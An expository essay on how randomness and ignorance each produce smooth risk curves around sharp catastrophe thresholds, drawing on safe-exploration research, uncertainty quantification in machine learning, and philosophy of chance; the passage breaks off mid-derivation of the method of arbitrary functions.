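# Randomness and ignorance as sources of smooth catastrophe risk

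## Sharp thresholds, smooth risk curves and two ways of averaging

Engineers and designers of learning algorithms often describe a danger by a risk curve, which gives the probability of catastrophe as a function of a system's state or of the action someone takes. A catastrophe here is an outcome that nobody can undo or compensate for later. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) uses the word for irreparable errors and gives the example of a self-driving car, which cannot make up for a crash however well it drives afterwards. The harm need not be large in scale, so a serious medical error also counts.

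Many catastrophes begin at a sharp threshold, often called a cliff, where the outcome jumps from safe to catastrophic. In nuclear safety, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines a "cliff edge effect" as severely abnormal conditions that follow an abrupt transition in a facility after a small deviation in a parameter.

Yet the risk curves for such dangers are usually smooth. A building either collapses in an earthquake or stays up, but *When addressing epistemic uncertainty in a lognormal fragility function* (Porter, 2017) analyses fragility functions that rise gradually from 0 to 1 as the shaking gets stronger. The smoothness can come from real randomness, from somebody's ignorance of where the threshold lies, or from both. Its source greatly affects what we can infer about the world from the curve.

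### A walker near an edge

A walker is on a cliff path at distance d from the edge. The ground is firm right up to the edge and the drop is fatal, so the threshold is perfectly sharp.

In the first case the walker knows exactly where the edge is, but the day is windy. On each walk a gust pushes the walker sideways by a random amount, which follows a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 m. The next walk brings a fresh gust. The walker falls if the push towards the edge exceeds d. At d = 1 m that takes a push of two standard deviations, which has probability Φ(−2), or about 2.3%. (Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution: Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable comes out below x.)

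In the second case, the air is still and the walker keeps exactly to the chosen line, but the map shows the edge slightly in the wrong place. The map's error is also normally distributed, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 m. The walker stays 1 m from the edge as drawn, and falls if the real edge is more than 1 m further inland than the map shows. Since 1 m is two standard deviations, the probability of a fall is again Φ(−2), or about 2.3%.

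Both cases give the same risk curve, Φ(−d/0.5), so the probability of a fall is 16% at d = 0.5 m, 0.13% at 1.5 m and 0.003% at 2 m. Someone given only the curve could not tell which of the two walks it described.

However, d is the true distance to the edge on the windy day, but on the still day it is the distance shown on the map. If we plot the still-day walker's probability of falling against the true distance instead, the curve is no longer smooth. The probability is 0 on one side of the edge and 1 on the other.

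### Randomness and ignorance

The two sources are usually called aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. TU Delft's *Uncertainty Classification*, a page of teaching material, traces the first term to the Latin *alea*, the rolling of dice, and the second to the Greek *episteme*, knowledge. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the states or dynamics themselves, like the gusts. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what somebody does not know, like the true position of the edge, so a better map would help only the second walker. In *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026) describe aleatoric uncertainty as a property of the structure under study that no amount of data reduces, and epistemic uncertainty as a property of the observer that shrinks as the observer learns more.

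Both ideas are about as old as probability theory. Fox and Ulkumen (2011) find the aleatoric one in the work of Pascal and Fermat on how to divide the stakes of an interrupted game of chance, where the outcome can differ each time one plays. They find the epistemic one in Pascal's wager, which depends on whether God exists, something that is either true or false. The gusts are like the game and the map is like the wager. The line between the two can be disputed in harder cases, since even a die roll is deterministic for anyone with enough microscopic information, as Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026) point out in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*.

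Both 2.3% figures are averages, but over different things. On the windy day, the average is over gusts in a single world where the edge stays put. If the wind really is random, the result is a chance, meaning an objective probability that does not depend on anyone's beliefs. On the still day, the average is over possible worlds, each with its edge in a different place, and in each of them the outcome of the walk is already settled. The result is an assessed risk, meaning the probability of catastrophe found by averaging over somebody's uncertainty.

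*Sequential Bayesian optimal experimental design for structural reliability analysis (2020)* separates randomness from ignorance by averaging over the random variables only, so the failure probability is itself an uncertain quantity. That quantity is 2.3% for the walker in the wind. For the walker with the bad map it is either 0 or 1, never 2.3%, with 97.7% of the weight on 0 and 2.3% on 1.

The spread of outcomes splits in the same way. If a fall scores 1 and a safe walk scores 0, the variance of the score at 1 m is 0.023 × 0.977, or about 0.022, for both the gusts and the bad map. The law of total variance, which Haußmann and colleagues use to separate the two kinds of uncertainty, divides this variance into two terms: the variance that would remain, on average, if the unknown facts became known, and the variance in the prediction as those facts range over their possible values. The whole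 0.022 is in the first term for the gusts and in the second for the bad map, so nobody can recover the split from the total alone.

### When both sources are present

Most real cases mix the two. Suppose the gusts have a standard deviation of 0.3 m and the map error one of 0.4 m, and suppose they are independent. The walker falls if the push towards the edge plus the inland error of the map exceeds d. The variances of independent quantities add, so the sum has a standard deviation of √(0.3² + 0.4²) = √0.25 = 0.5 m. With normal errors the risk curve is then exactly the one from before, and the assessed risk at 1 m is once more 2.3%. Write s for the total spread and the general formula is

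p(d) = Φ(−d/s), where s = √(s_gust² + s_map²).

This formula is standard in structural reliability. Li and colleagues state it for a structure with a random resistance and a random load, which fails when the load exceeds the resistance. If the mean resistance is 50 and the mean load is 20, with standard deviations of 10 and 4, the mean margin is 30, its standard deviation is √116 ≈ 10.8, and the failure probability is about 0.27%. Both spreads in their example are aleatoric. The arithmetic would be the same if one of them came from ignorance, which may be partly why, as they complain, many analysts still confuse randomness with ignorance.

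Earthquake engineers often merge aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty on purpose. Porter describes the common practice of combining the two spreads as the square root of the sum of their squares and using the result in a single fragility function. The spreads are measured on a logarithmic scale, and if a building's capacity is the product of two uncorrelated lognormal factors, the variances of the logarithms add. Widening the curve without also raising the median capacity tends to bias loss estimates upwards, so some engineers raise the median when they widen the curve.

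Added ignorance can greatly increase the assessed risk. If the walker has a perfect map and faces gusts of 0.3 m, the probability of a fall at 1 m is Φ(−3.33), about 0.04%. Adding the 0.4 m map error raises the assessed risk to 2.3%, more than fifty times as much, although neither the wind nor the cliff has changed.

What the merged curve leaves out is the range of curves behind it. According to *Uncertainty quantification and global sensitivity analysis of seismic fragility curves using kriging (2022)*, a seismic fragility curve is strictly speaking a whole family of curves, and the single curve that people usually quote is the mean. In the mixed case the family has one member for each place where the edge might be. For a walker 1 m from the edge as drawn:

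| Where the real edge lies | Probability of a fall, given that edge |
| --- | --- |
| 0.4 m further out than drawn | about 0.0002% |
| exactly as drawn | 0.04% |
| 0.4 m further inland | 2.3% |
| 0.8 m further inland | 25% |

The walker's actual cliff matches one of these rows, or a case between or beyond them. The merged 2.3% is the average risk across all these possible edges, weighted by how plausible each one is, and most of it comes from the less likely, high-risk edges.

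### How steep the curve gets

The slope of Φ(−d/s) is steepest at d = 0, where its size is 1/(s√(2π)), or roughly 0.4/s. For a total spread of 0.5 m, the slope there is about 0.8 per metre, so a step of 10 cm at the edge changes the probability of a fall by about 8 percentage points. At 1 m from the edge, the slope is only about 0.11 per metre.

The steepest slope matters because it supplies a Lipschitz constant, L, a bound on how fast a function changes per unit of distance. A risk curve p has Lipschitz constant L if

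|p(d) − p(d′)| ≤ L·|d − d′|

for every pair of distances d and d′. Here L = 0.8 per metre will do. The constant grows as the spread shrinks:

| Total spread s | Risk at 1 m | Risk at 0.1 m | Steepest slope, per metre |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 m | 16% | 46% | 0.4 |
| 0.5 m | 2.3% | 42% | 0.8 |
| 0.25 m | 0.003% | 34% | 1.6 |
| 0.1 m | practically 0 | 16% | 4 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | no finite bound |

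When s = 0, there is no wind or map error, and the curve is a step. The probability of a fall changes by 1 over an arbitrarily short distance, so no finite L exists.

In still air, according to the last column, redrawing the map so that its error falls from 0.5 m to 0.1 m multiplies L by five. This happens even though the cliff is as sharp as before and only the walker's knowledge has improved. On the windy day, L changes only when the wind changes.

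### Why anyone wants smoothness

An explorer on dangerous ground cannot find out which places are deadly by trying them. The explorer has to judge each new place in advance from the places already visited, and a Lipschitz constant makes that possible.

Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, give a clear version of the rule. Their example is a rover on Mars that has to find its way over unfamiliar terrain. Every location has a safety score, the rover must stay where the score is at least some threshold h, and it starts from a few locations that it knows to be safe. It takes noisy measurements along the way, which yield a lower bound l(s′) on the score at a location s′. A new location s then counts as safe if some location s′ in the safe set satisfies

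l(s′) − L·‖s − s′‖ ≥ h,

where ‖s − s′‖ is the distance between them. If the threshold is 0, the score at s′ is at least 0.6 and L is 0.2 per metre, then every location within 3 m passes the test. (The rover must also be able to get there and back.) It can drive out, measure again and push the boundary further. The same bound covers the ground between two stopping points, which is how *Safe Stochastic Explorer (2026)* uses it. Every point on a straight path of length D lies within D/2 of one end, so the score on the way can drop at most L·D/2 below the lower of the two ends, and a stricter threshold at both ends keeps the whole path safe.

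Murali and colleagues call the assumption very common in their field. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, go further and argue that this kind of exploration requires some form of continuity. An explorer can collect data only inside the zone already known to be safe. Once that zone is as large as current knowledge permits, the explorer must learn about what lies outside to enlarge it, and can do so from inside data only if the environment behaves similarly on both sides of the boundary. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) makes much the same point about SafeOpt, a well-known family of algorithms that try only inputs they can classify as safe with high probability. These algorithms infer how an input behaves from how its neighbours behave.

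Smoothness can be assumed of different quantities. The rover's safety score can be smooth even at a cliff. If the score is distance to the edge, it changes by at most 1 m for every metre walked, and a rover that can measure it can detect the edge before reaching it. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, limit how quickly the reward for acting can change between inputs, so that an agent for whom one mistake may be irreparable can act on inputs close to familiar ones and abstain far away from them. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, apply the limit to the probability of avoiding catastrophe. Their agent can ask a mentor what to do, and they assume that reusing the mentor's advice from a similar situation lowers the probability of avoiding catastrophe by at most L times the distance between the two situations. Formal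 guarantees for such learners rest on this assumption. They note that the agent never observes this probability, only whether a catastrophe happened.

The bound on the probability is the one that corresponds to the walker's risk curve. On the windy day, a walker who knows that the risk at 1.5 m is 0.13% and that L is 0.8 per metre can conclude that the risk at 1.4 m is at most 8.1%. The true figure is 0.26%, so the bound is correct but crude, because it allows for the steepest slope anywhere on the curve. For a step of 1 cm, it gives less than 1%.

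The assumption might fail if risk has a sharp threshold. In the 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues give the example of a spot on an X-ray. Spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm look like nearly the same case, but the risk of cancer could jump at 3 mm. They reply that a better description of the situation would not count the two spots as similar, and that the agent doesn't need to have that description as long as it can tell how far it is from the nearest familiar case. This seems fair for a doctor who knows about the jump. It helps the walker less, because the edge is unmarked, and a measure of distance that puts its two sides far apart depends on where the edge is.

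On the still day the walker can do the same calculation as on the windy one. The risk is 0.13% at 1.5 m on the map and L = 0.8 per metre, so the risk at 1.4 m is at most 8.1%. This is correct as a statement about assessed risk. But if the real edge lies between those two lines, a 10 cm step takes the walker from complete safety to certain death. Is a place next to a safe one still nearly as safe when only the walker's own uncertainty is smooth?

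## Telling randomness from ignorance

In the story, the windy day and the bad map were easy to tell apart because we were told which was which. Engineers and statisticians have to decide for themselves, and they use three different definitions of aleatoric uncertainty. By the first, uncertainty is aleatoric if it is inherent in the thing under study; by the second, if no amount of data would reduce it; and by the third, if the person building the model sees no way to reduce it. The definitions often agree, but they differ in some of the cases that matter most for catastrophe risk.

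### Inherent, irreducible or a modeller's choice

*Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (2026) gives the traditional definition of aleatoric uncertainty as the uncertainty that remains even under perfect knowledge. Li and colleagues use the wind load on a building as an example. The wind is random, but engineers estimate its long-term statistics from past records, so their model of the randomness also involves some ignorance. Similarly, the walker on the cliff could be wrong that the gusts have a standard deviation of 0.5 m.

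The weak point of the definition is the term "perfect knowledge". With enough microscopic information, anyone could predict a gust or a die roll. On a strict reading, then, the gusts are also a matter of ignorance, and very little counts as random. Haußmann and colleagues name the clearest exception, quantum events such as radioactive decay. In the standard theory, the randomness of these events follows from physical law, and a more detailed model would not remove it. On a looser reading the gusts count as random, but the definition doesn't say how much detail "perfect knowledge" should then cover.

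*It's all in your head* (2026) avoids the problem by treating every probability as somebody's rational degree of belief, even where the uncertainty comes from chance. It draws on a theorem by the statistician Bruno de Finetti. Suppose someone thinks that the order of the results in an endless series of coin tosses carries no information. The theorem shows that their beliefs have the same form as if the coin had a fixed but unknown long-run frequency of heads and every toss were an independent draw at that frequency. So even if all probability is belief, part of the uncertainty is about the frequency, which is settled once, and part is about the result of each new toss. *The role of epistemic uncertainty in risk analysis* argues that the prominence of probability theory has blurred this sort of difference, because Bayesians use a single distribution whatever the source of the uncertainty.

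Machine learning researchers usually define the two kinds of uncertainty by whether they can be reduced. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) quotes the most cited version, from a 2017 paper by Kendall and Gal, which describes epistemic uncertainty as "uncertainty which can be explained away given enough data". One can check this by collecting more data and seeing whether the uncertainty shrinks, but the result depends on what counts as data. *JUCAL* (2026), which presents a method for calibrating both kinds of uncertainty in classifiers, describes aleatoric uncertainty as the part that more samples of the same sort cannot reduce, but acknowledges that measuring additional features of each case can reduce it. A wind gauge a little upwind of the path might reduce the walker's uncertainty in this way.

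Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, leave the classification to the modeller. An uncertainty is epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatoric otherwise. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) likewise calls the distinction a decision about where to stop refining, not a property of the world. Two competent engineers can therefore label the same uncertainty differently without either being wrong.

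However, the modeller doesn't get to choose the consequences of these labels. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen warn that epistemic uncertainty can make random events depend on one another, and that a modeller who mistakes its character may miss the dependence. Suppose everyone in a hiking club uses the same faulty map, and the publisher calls the error aleatoric because no new survey is possible, as this definition allows. Whatever the publisher calls the error, if the whole club takes the 1 m line on a still day, either all of them fall or none do.

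### When more data never helps

Young shows with a simple example that the reducibility definition fails. Each observation consists of an input X and a label, both either 0 or 1. J is the hidden result of a single fair coin flip made in advance. At X = 0, every label is a new coin flip, independent of J. At X = 1, every label equals J. All the training data come from X = 0, and the task is to predict the label at X = 1.

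The training labels follow the same distribution whether J is 0 or 1, so a million of them carry exactly as much information about J as none at all. The standard way to split the uncertainty about the label Y at X = 1 is

H(Y) = H(Y | J) + I(J; Y),

where every term also takes the training data as given. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is log 2 (about 0.69) for a fair coin flip and 0 for a certain outcome. H(Y | J) is the uncertainty that would remain if J became known, and it counts as aleatoric. I(J; Y) is the mutual information, the amount by which learning J would reduce the uncertainty about Y on average, and it counts as epistemic. Here H(Y) is log 2 and H(Y | J) is 0, so the whole log 2 is epistemic.

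But no amount of training data reduces this uncertainty, so by the reducibility definition it must be aleatoric rather than epistemic, even though the aleatoric term is zero. Young concludes that no classification can satisfy both the field's usual measure and its usual definition. A single label observed at X = 1 reveals J and removes the uncertainty completely.

Young therefore treats reducibility as dependent on how data are acquired, and replaces the two categories with three. Aleatoric uncertainty remains even when J is known. Sample-reducible epistemic uncertainty shrinks with more of the same data. Mechanism-reducible epistemic uncertainty shrinks only with data from elsewhere. A walker who has spent years on a path 10 m inland is in much the same position as the learner in the example. Another thousand walks there would not reveal which side of a particular ledge the edge runs on,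 but one visit by a surveyor would.

The source of the data matters a lot in a noisier version of the example. If a label at X = 1 matches J only 90% of the time, the epistemic part is about 0.37. Data from X = 0 still don't reduce it, while k observations at X = 1 bring it below 0.6^k, which is less than 0.007 for k = 10. When the data come from both sources, progress depends on the rare observations at X = 1. If they make up one training point in a thousand, Young's lower bound implies that at least a quarter of the epistemic part remains after 780 points. Safety records are probably often like this, since most come from normal operation and few from near the threshold.

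More data from the wrong region can even increase epistemic uncertainty slightly. Young compares two candidate models that agree in the region the data come from but differ in scale beyond it. As the number of data points rose from 2 to 32, the epistemic part at a point just outside the region rose from 0.0115 to 0.0145. The extra data sharpened each candidate's prediction there, so it mattered more which candidate was right.

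One could reply that the definition isn't meant so literally, and that "reducible" only means reducible in principle, by some data or other. Young answers that this gives up the definition as stated, because one now has to specify the data. Engineers also follow the literal reading in practice, for instance when they respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more samples from the same source. This seems right, but the example refutes only a fairly narrow claim. J is a settled fact that somebody could know, so uncertainty about it is ignorance by the traditional definition, and the distinction between randomness and ignorance still holds.

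### Why the two are hard to separate in practice

Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that researchers use these two terms for too many quantities. "Aleatoric" has meant the spread in the training data, the spread in the evaluation data, the uncertainty a model would still have after infinite data, and the model's current estimate of that remaining uncertainty. Bickford Smith and colleagues propose starting from a decision and a loss function instead. They define uncertainty as the expected loss of the action that looks best, and its reducible part as how much new data would lower that loss on average. The reducible part is well defined only for a given loss, learning method and policy for gathering data.

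Suppose the walker loses 1 by falling and 0.01 by staying at home. At 1 m from the edge, the risk of falling is 2.3% on both the windy day and the still day, so the walker stays at home and loses 0.01. Suppose a surveyor can then find the edge before the still-day walker decides. That walker stays at home only if the edge lies inland of the line, which has probability 2.3%, so the expected loss falls to 0.00023. The survey does not reduce the windy-day walker's loss.

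The definitions conflict even in small examples. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, list seven schools of thought and describe a learner who has narrowed the probability of an event to either 0 or 1. Researchers who measure epistemic uncertainty by how much the remaining hypotheses disagree would say the learner's is maximal, while those who measure it by how many hypotheses remain would say it is close to zero. The still-day walker is in a similar position.

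Researchers have to estimate the two kinds of uncertainty from data, and the estimates tend to move together. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments by Mucsányi and others in which estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. Bad estimators could explain this, but Kirchhof and colleagues also describe a prediction interval for a simple linear model that does not split into a sum of an aleatoric and an epistemic part. The walker's two spreads don't add up either, but their variances do, so this objection applies only to some measures.

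In *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) describe errors that seem more worrying for catastrophe risk. They keep the distinction between randomness and ignorance as a concept and test whether common methods can recover it. They generated artificial data from a curve that is hard to learn on the left, where there is almost no noise, and easy to learn on the right, where the data are noisy. They then trained an ensemble, a set of neural networks that start from different random settings, and used the disagreement between the networks to estimate ignorance. On the left, the networks missed the true curve in much the same way, so the estimate of noise was far too high and the estimate of ignorance too low. An engineer who relied on these estimates would mistake a gap in knowledge for randomness that nobody can reduce.

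Young found a related failure in the noisy version of the hidden-coin example, where the true epistemic part is 0.37. During training, the estimate based on the ensemble's disagreement fell from 0.231 to 0.00035 because all the networks converged on the same 50:50 prediction, although none had learned anything about J.

Defenders of the distinction have answered some of these criticisms. *JUCAL* replies to Kirchhof and colleagues that most of the competing formulas roughly agree on which cases are more uncertain, and that the learner split between 0 and 1 has very high epistemic uncertainty. Researchers also disagree about whether the error left over when a model is too simple, such as a straight line fitted to curved data, counts as aleatoric. *JUCAL* points out that this conflict disappears once the model is flexible enough to fit the truth. But Jiménez and colleagues show that a network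 that could represent the true curve may still miss it when data are limited and its training favours simpler curves. They recommend treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds in safety-critical work. Kirchhof and colleagues would keep both terms, as long as people say exactly what they mean by them.

### Four hard cases

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, note that knowing the full physical state of a tossed coin or a rolled die would turn aleatoric uncertainty into epistemic uncertainty. They conclude that the boundary between the two depends on the experimental apparatus available. Watching more tosses of a fair coin would not help to predict the next one, but a fast enough camera might. Once the coin has landed under somebody's hand, the result is settled, although the probability is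 still one half for anyone who hasn't looked.

A pseudo-random generator is a program that computes random-looking numbers from a starting value called the seed. With a fixed seed, nothing about the output is inherently random. Anyone who has the program and the seed can compute every number in advance, but to everyone else the numbers can be as unpredictable as coin tosses. Suppose a machine draws a number between 0 and 1 at every step and does something dangerous if the number exceeds 0.999. Within a run, each step brings a new number. But if the machine restarts from the same seed every morning, it draws the same numbers every day, and if the manufacturer puts the same seed in every machine, they all reach a dangerous number at the same step. Calling the uncertainty "aleatoric" or "epistemic" doesn't show whether the draws repeat across days or machines.

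For weather, whether uncertainty counts as randomness or ignorance depends on when one asks. A forecaster can say something useful about tomorrow's wind but almost nothing about the wind on the same date next year, so some of the uncertainty can be reduced now and the rest only later. It is also unclear what population tomorrow would be a random draw from. The statistician's blog post *Meaning and randomness* (2023) makes this point about clouds. To treat a cloud as a random sample, we have to imagine a population of clouds on days and in places that we declare equivalent, mostly to justify the statistical method afterwards. The objection is weaker when somebody does face many similar days, as a regular walker does.

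In the last case, 2% of the pressure vessels from a factory have a hidden crack and will burst at full load. Li and colleagues count random variation in material properties and dimensions as aleatoric, which makes sense for the factory. *Linking Models and Experiments, Volume 2* describes the corresponding interpretation of reliability as the proportion of systems that meet the requirement when many go into service with random loads, geometries and materials. But a single owner's vessel is either cracked or sound, and an X-ray would show which. The same 2% therefore describes randomness across the factory's vessels and the owner's ignorance about one of them, and both interpretations are correct.

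### Three questions for catastrophe

PNNL, an American national laboratory, ran into this difficulty in a nuclear safety analysis. The model and almost all of its inputs were deterministic, which made it hard to decide whether to label the uncertainty in an input as randomness or ignorance. The analysts therefore tested whether the labels changed the study's conclusions, which is a sensible standard. For catastrophe risk, three questions cover most of the ways the label could matter: whether each exposure brings a new draw of the quantity, who could learn it and how, and whether it varies across the cases being counted.

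An exposure is an occasion on which the catastrophe could happen, such as one walk. If every exposure brings a new draw, as with the gusts, the risk comes from renewed randomness. If one value holds for all exposures and nobody at risk knows it, as with the position of the edge, the risk comes from a fixed unknown. Fox and Ulkumen give the example of the raid on Osama bin Laden's compound, where his presence was already a fact beforehand but the success of the raid could have gone either way. This distinction applies whether or not deterministic devices have real chances, since pseudo-random numbers also change from step to step. It matters to the walker because a safe walk in the wind leaves the next one as dangerous as before, while a safe walk along the 1 m line on the still day shows that the line is safe. Some cases fall in between, such as an edge that crumbles a little every winter.

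We can tell randomness from ignorance by asking who could learn the quantity, and how, instead of asking whether the uncertainty is "reducible". Young, Bickford Smith and colleagues, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues all conclude that reducibility depends on the available source of information. For catastrophe, it also matters whether that source is safe to use. A surveyor can find the edge from a distance, but a walker with no instruments may be able to find it only by going over. A single observation would then reduce the walker's uncertainty, but it is too dangerous to make. It also matters who has the information, because the factory may have X-rayed a vessel whose owner has never seen the image.

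The 2% probability can describe either variation among vessels or uncertainty about their common design. If the cracks vary from vessel to vessel, roughly one vessel in fifty will burst at full load, and an insurer can plan for that. If 2% is instead an engineer's degree of belief that the common design has a fatal flaw, then either every vessel has the flaw or none does.

| Quantity | New draw at each exposure? | Who could learn it, and how? | Does it vary across the cases counted? |
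| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gust of wind | Yes | A forecaster, partly and at short notice | Yes, across walks |
| Position of the edge | No | A surveyor safely, or a walker by falling | Not across walks on the same cliff |
| Coin toss | Yes | Someone with a fast enough camera | Yes, across tosses |
| Pseudo-random number, fixed seed | At each step, but not after a restart | Anyone with the program and the seed | Not across machines with the same seed |
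| Crack in a pressure vessel | No | The factory or the owner, by X-ray | Yes across vessels, no across uses of one vessel |
| Flaw in a shared design | No | The designer, by analysis or by testing one unit | No |

We can ask these questions only about quantities that someone has thought to include in the model. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* has a separate category, ontological uncertainty, for doubt about whether a model has the right variables. For example, the walker's model includes the wind and the edge but has no variable for an overhang that gives way under a person's weight.

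## What an objective chance of catastrophe requires

On the windy day, the walker's 2.3% counted as a chance only if the wind was really random. Philosophers disagree about what that requires. Someone who says "the chance of catastrophe here is 2%" means the claim to be true or false regardless of what anyone believes, so some fact about the world must make it true or false. Rosenthal (2012), in *Probabilities as Ratios of Ranges in Initial-State Spaces*, calls such facts "chancemakers". The candidates include basic tendencies in nature, how often things happen, the best overall summary of the world's history, and the physics of the process that produces the outcome.

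### The Principal Principle

Most philosophers agree that a chance should guide belief. In *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980), David Lewis imagines that you are sure a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. You then learn that its centre of mass is displaced, that it landed heads in 86 of its last 100 tosses, and that duplicates of it landed heads about 90% of the time over thousands of tosses. If you remain sure that the chance is 50%, Lewis thinks you should still be 50% confident of heads, because the other evidence bears on the toss only by bearing on the chance.

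Lewis named the general rule the Principal Principle because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Chance versus Randomness* explains, he thought it captured all we know about chance. Vranas states it in terms of credence, or degree of belief. If you know that the chance of A is x, and E is any admissible evidence, then

credence in A, given E and that the chance of A is x = x.

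Roughly, evidence is admissible if it is relevant to A only through the chance of A. For a coin toss, records of earlier tosses are admissible, but a film of the coin landing is not.

So an engineer who knows that a tank has a 2% chance of exploding should be 2% confident that it will explode. But being reasonably 2% confident of an explosion doesn't mean that its objective chance is 2%. Given the map, it was reasonable for the still-day walker to be 2.3% confident of a fall, but the objective chance of a fall was not 2.3%.

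### Propensities, frequencies and best systems

The most direct proposal is that chances are propensities, basic features of the physical world that attach to single events. An atom can have a 2% propensity to decay in the next hour even if no other atom of its kind ever exists. Rosenthal objects that nobody can say what a propensity is, except that it makes a certain degree of belief appropriate, and that nobody can explain why belief should follow it. Propensities also require the future to be open, so they may suit radioactive decay but don't help with gusts or brakes if those are deterministic.

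A second proposal identifies chances with actual frequencies. In *Probability Out Of Determinism*, Strevens shows what is wrong with this by imagining three universes. In the first, people make 10,000 draws from an urn of half red and half white balls, and about 50% are red. In the second, the urn is the same, but by a fluke 90% of the draws are red. The third contains a country, Chimerica, which has 200 presidents before it dies out, 20 of them named James. If chances are frequencies, the chance of drawing red is 50% in the first universe and 90% in the second, and the chance of a president being named James is 10%. But only the 50% reflects the nature of the process that produced it. Strevens tests this by considering further trials. Another 500 draws from either urn would very likely give about half red, and further Chimerican elections would not be particularly likely to produce 10% Jameses.

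Rosenthal adds that a fair die can land on six n times in a row, with probability (1/6)^n, however large n is. If chances were frequencies, then in a history with only sixes, the chance of a six would have been 1 all along. The chance on each throw would also depend on how the other throws turned out.

This is a serious problem for catastrophes, which are usually rare. Suppose a type of reactor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a meltdown per year, and the whole fleet runs for 500 reactor-years before it closes. There is a 95% probability of no meltdown in that time, so the frequency would most likely be zero even though a meltdown was possible.

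Lewis's own account is more flexible because it lets chances differ slightly from frequencies. Of all the true ways to systematise the history of the world, the best system is the one that best combines simplicity, informativeness and fit with the facts. The laws of nature are the theorems of that system, and the chances are the probabilities in those laws. If 49.7% of all coin tosses land heads, the best system could still put the chance of heads at 50%, because the rounder figure makes the law simpler.

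However, they can't depart very far. If a die has a 1/6 chance of landing six and the throws are independent, there is a tiny positive chance that nearly every throw in history lands six. The best system for that history would give six a chance near 1, so the 1/6 law assigns a positive chance to a future in which it would be false. Philosophers call this an "undermining future". Denying that the throws are fully independent would avoid this problem, but Rosenthal objects, I think rightly, that statistical tests should settle whether throws are independent, not a definition of chance.

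### Whether determinism leaves room for chance

In a deterministic world, the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. Schaffer argues in *Deterministic Chance?* that the only chances in such a world are 0 and 1, because nothing in between could have the connections to credence, possibility, time, intrinsicness, lawhood and causation that chance must have. The connection to possibility is probably the easiest to see. As Emery describes the reasoning in *Compatibilism about Chance and Determinism*, an event has a chance between 0 and 1 only if it could either happen or not happen, given the same history and the same laws. In a deterministic world, no event meets this condition. The windy-day walker's chance of falling would then be 0 or 1 before each gust arrives. McCoy (2019) also rejects deterministic chances in *No Chances in a Deterministic World*, and denies that the probabilities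 in classical statistical mechanics are a reason to accept them.

The main reply appeals to sciences that study things larger than particles. In *Deterministic Chance*, Glynn (2010) argues that these sciences have probabilistic laws even in deterministic worlds, and that their probabilities play the role of chance. He resolves the apparent conflict with the underlying laws by making chances relative to a level of description. A fall could then have a 100% chance at the level of air molecules and a 2.3% chance at the level of weather and walkers. Emery rejects the condition about possibility. She thinks it depends on either an unpopular view of time or considerations that would rule out chance altogether.

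Gallow, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Deterministic Chance*, presents intuitions for and against objective chance in deterministic processes. Diaconis and colleagues built a coin-tossing machine so precise that the coin always lands with the same face up as it started. These tosses hardly seem a matter of chance, yet an ordinary toss by hand might start in exactly the same way. On the other hand, a casino with a loaded die can't defend itself by saying that nobody knew about the loading. Whether a die is fair seems to depend on how its mass is distributed, not on what anyone knows.

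Gallow also suspects that some of the dispute is about the word "chance". Someone who thinks deterministic processes have only chances of 0 and 1 may accept everything he says about deterministic chances but call them something else. For catastrophe risk, the name matters less than whether a 2% figure describes a stable feature of the process or only someone's information about it.

### The wheel of fortune

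The method of arbitrary functions is one way to find such a feature. It derives a stable probability from deterministic physics, with only a weak assumption about how the process starts. According to *A Humean Guide to Spielraum Probabilities*, the method grew out of work by Johannes von Kries, and Henri Poincaré and Eberhard Hopf later developed it.

Gallow's version of the standard example is a wheel with 36 pockets of 10 degrees each, alternately black and red. A croupier gives the wheel an initial speed V, friction slows it at a constant rate δ, and it stops after turning through V²/2δ degrees. The pointer starts at the edge of a black pocket, so the result is black if the wheel turns through 0 to 10 degrees, red for 10 to 20, black for 20 to 30, and so on.

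If δ is 100 degrees per second per second, a wheel with an initial speed of 600 degrees per second turns through 1,800 degrees, or exactly five full turns. Speeds from 600 to about 601.7 give black, and speeds from there to about 603.3 give red. Strevens calls the rule that assigns an outcome to each initial speed the evolution function. If we write 1 for red and 0 for black, its graph is a long series of narrow steps up and down, which get narrower as the speed increases.

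In any range of speeds that covers at least a few bands, about half the speeds give red. Strevens calls this property microconstancy, which means that the proportion of starting conditions that lead to an outcome is the same in every small, but not too small, region. That proportion is the strike ratio, which here is one half. If a third of the pockets were red, and the red ones were spread evenly round the wheel, the strike ratio would be a third.

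Suppose the croupier's speeds vary from spin to spin with some probability density f. Divide the speeds into short intervals, each containing one black band and one red band, and let w_k be the width of interval k. If f varies slowly, it has roughly a constant value f_k within that interval. The probability that the speed falls in the interval is then about f_k·w_k, and the red part of it is r·f_k·w_k, where r is the strike ratio. Adding up all the intervals gives

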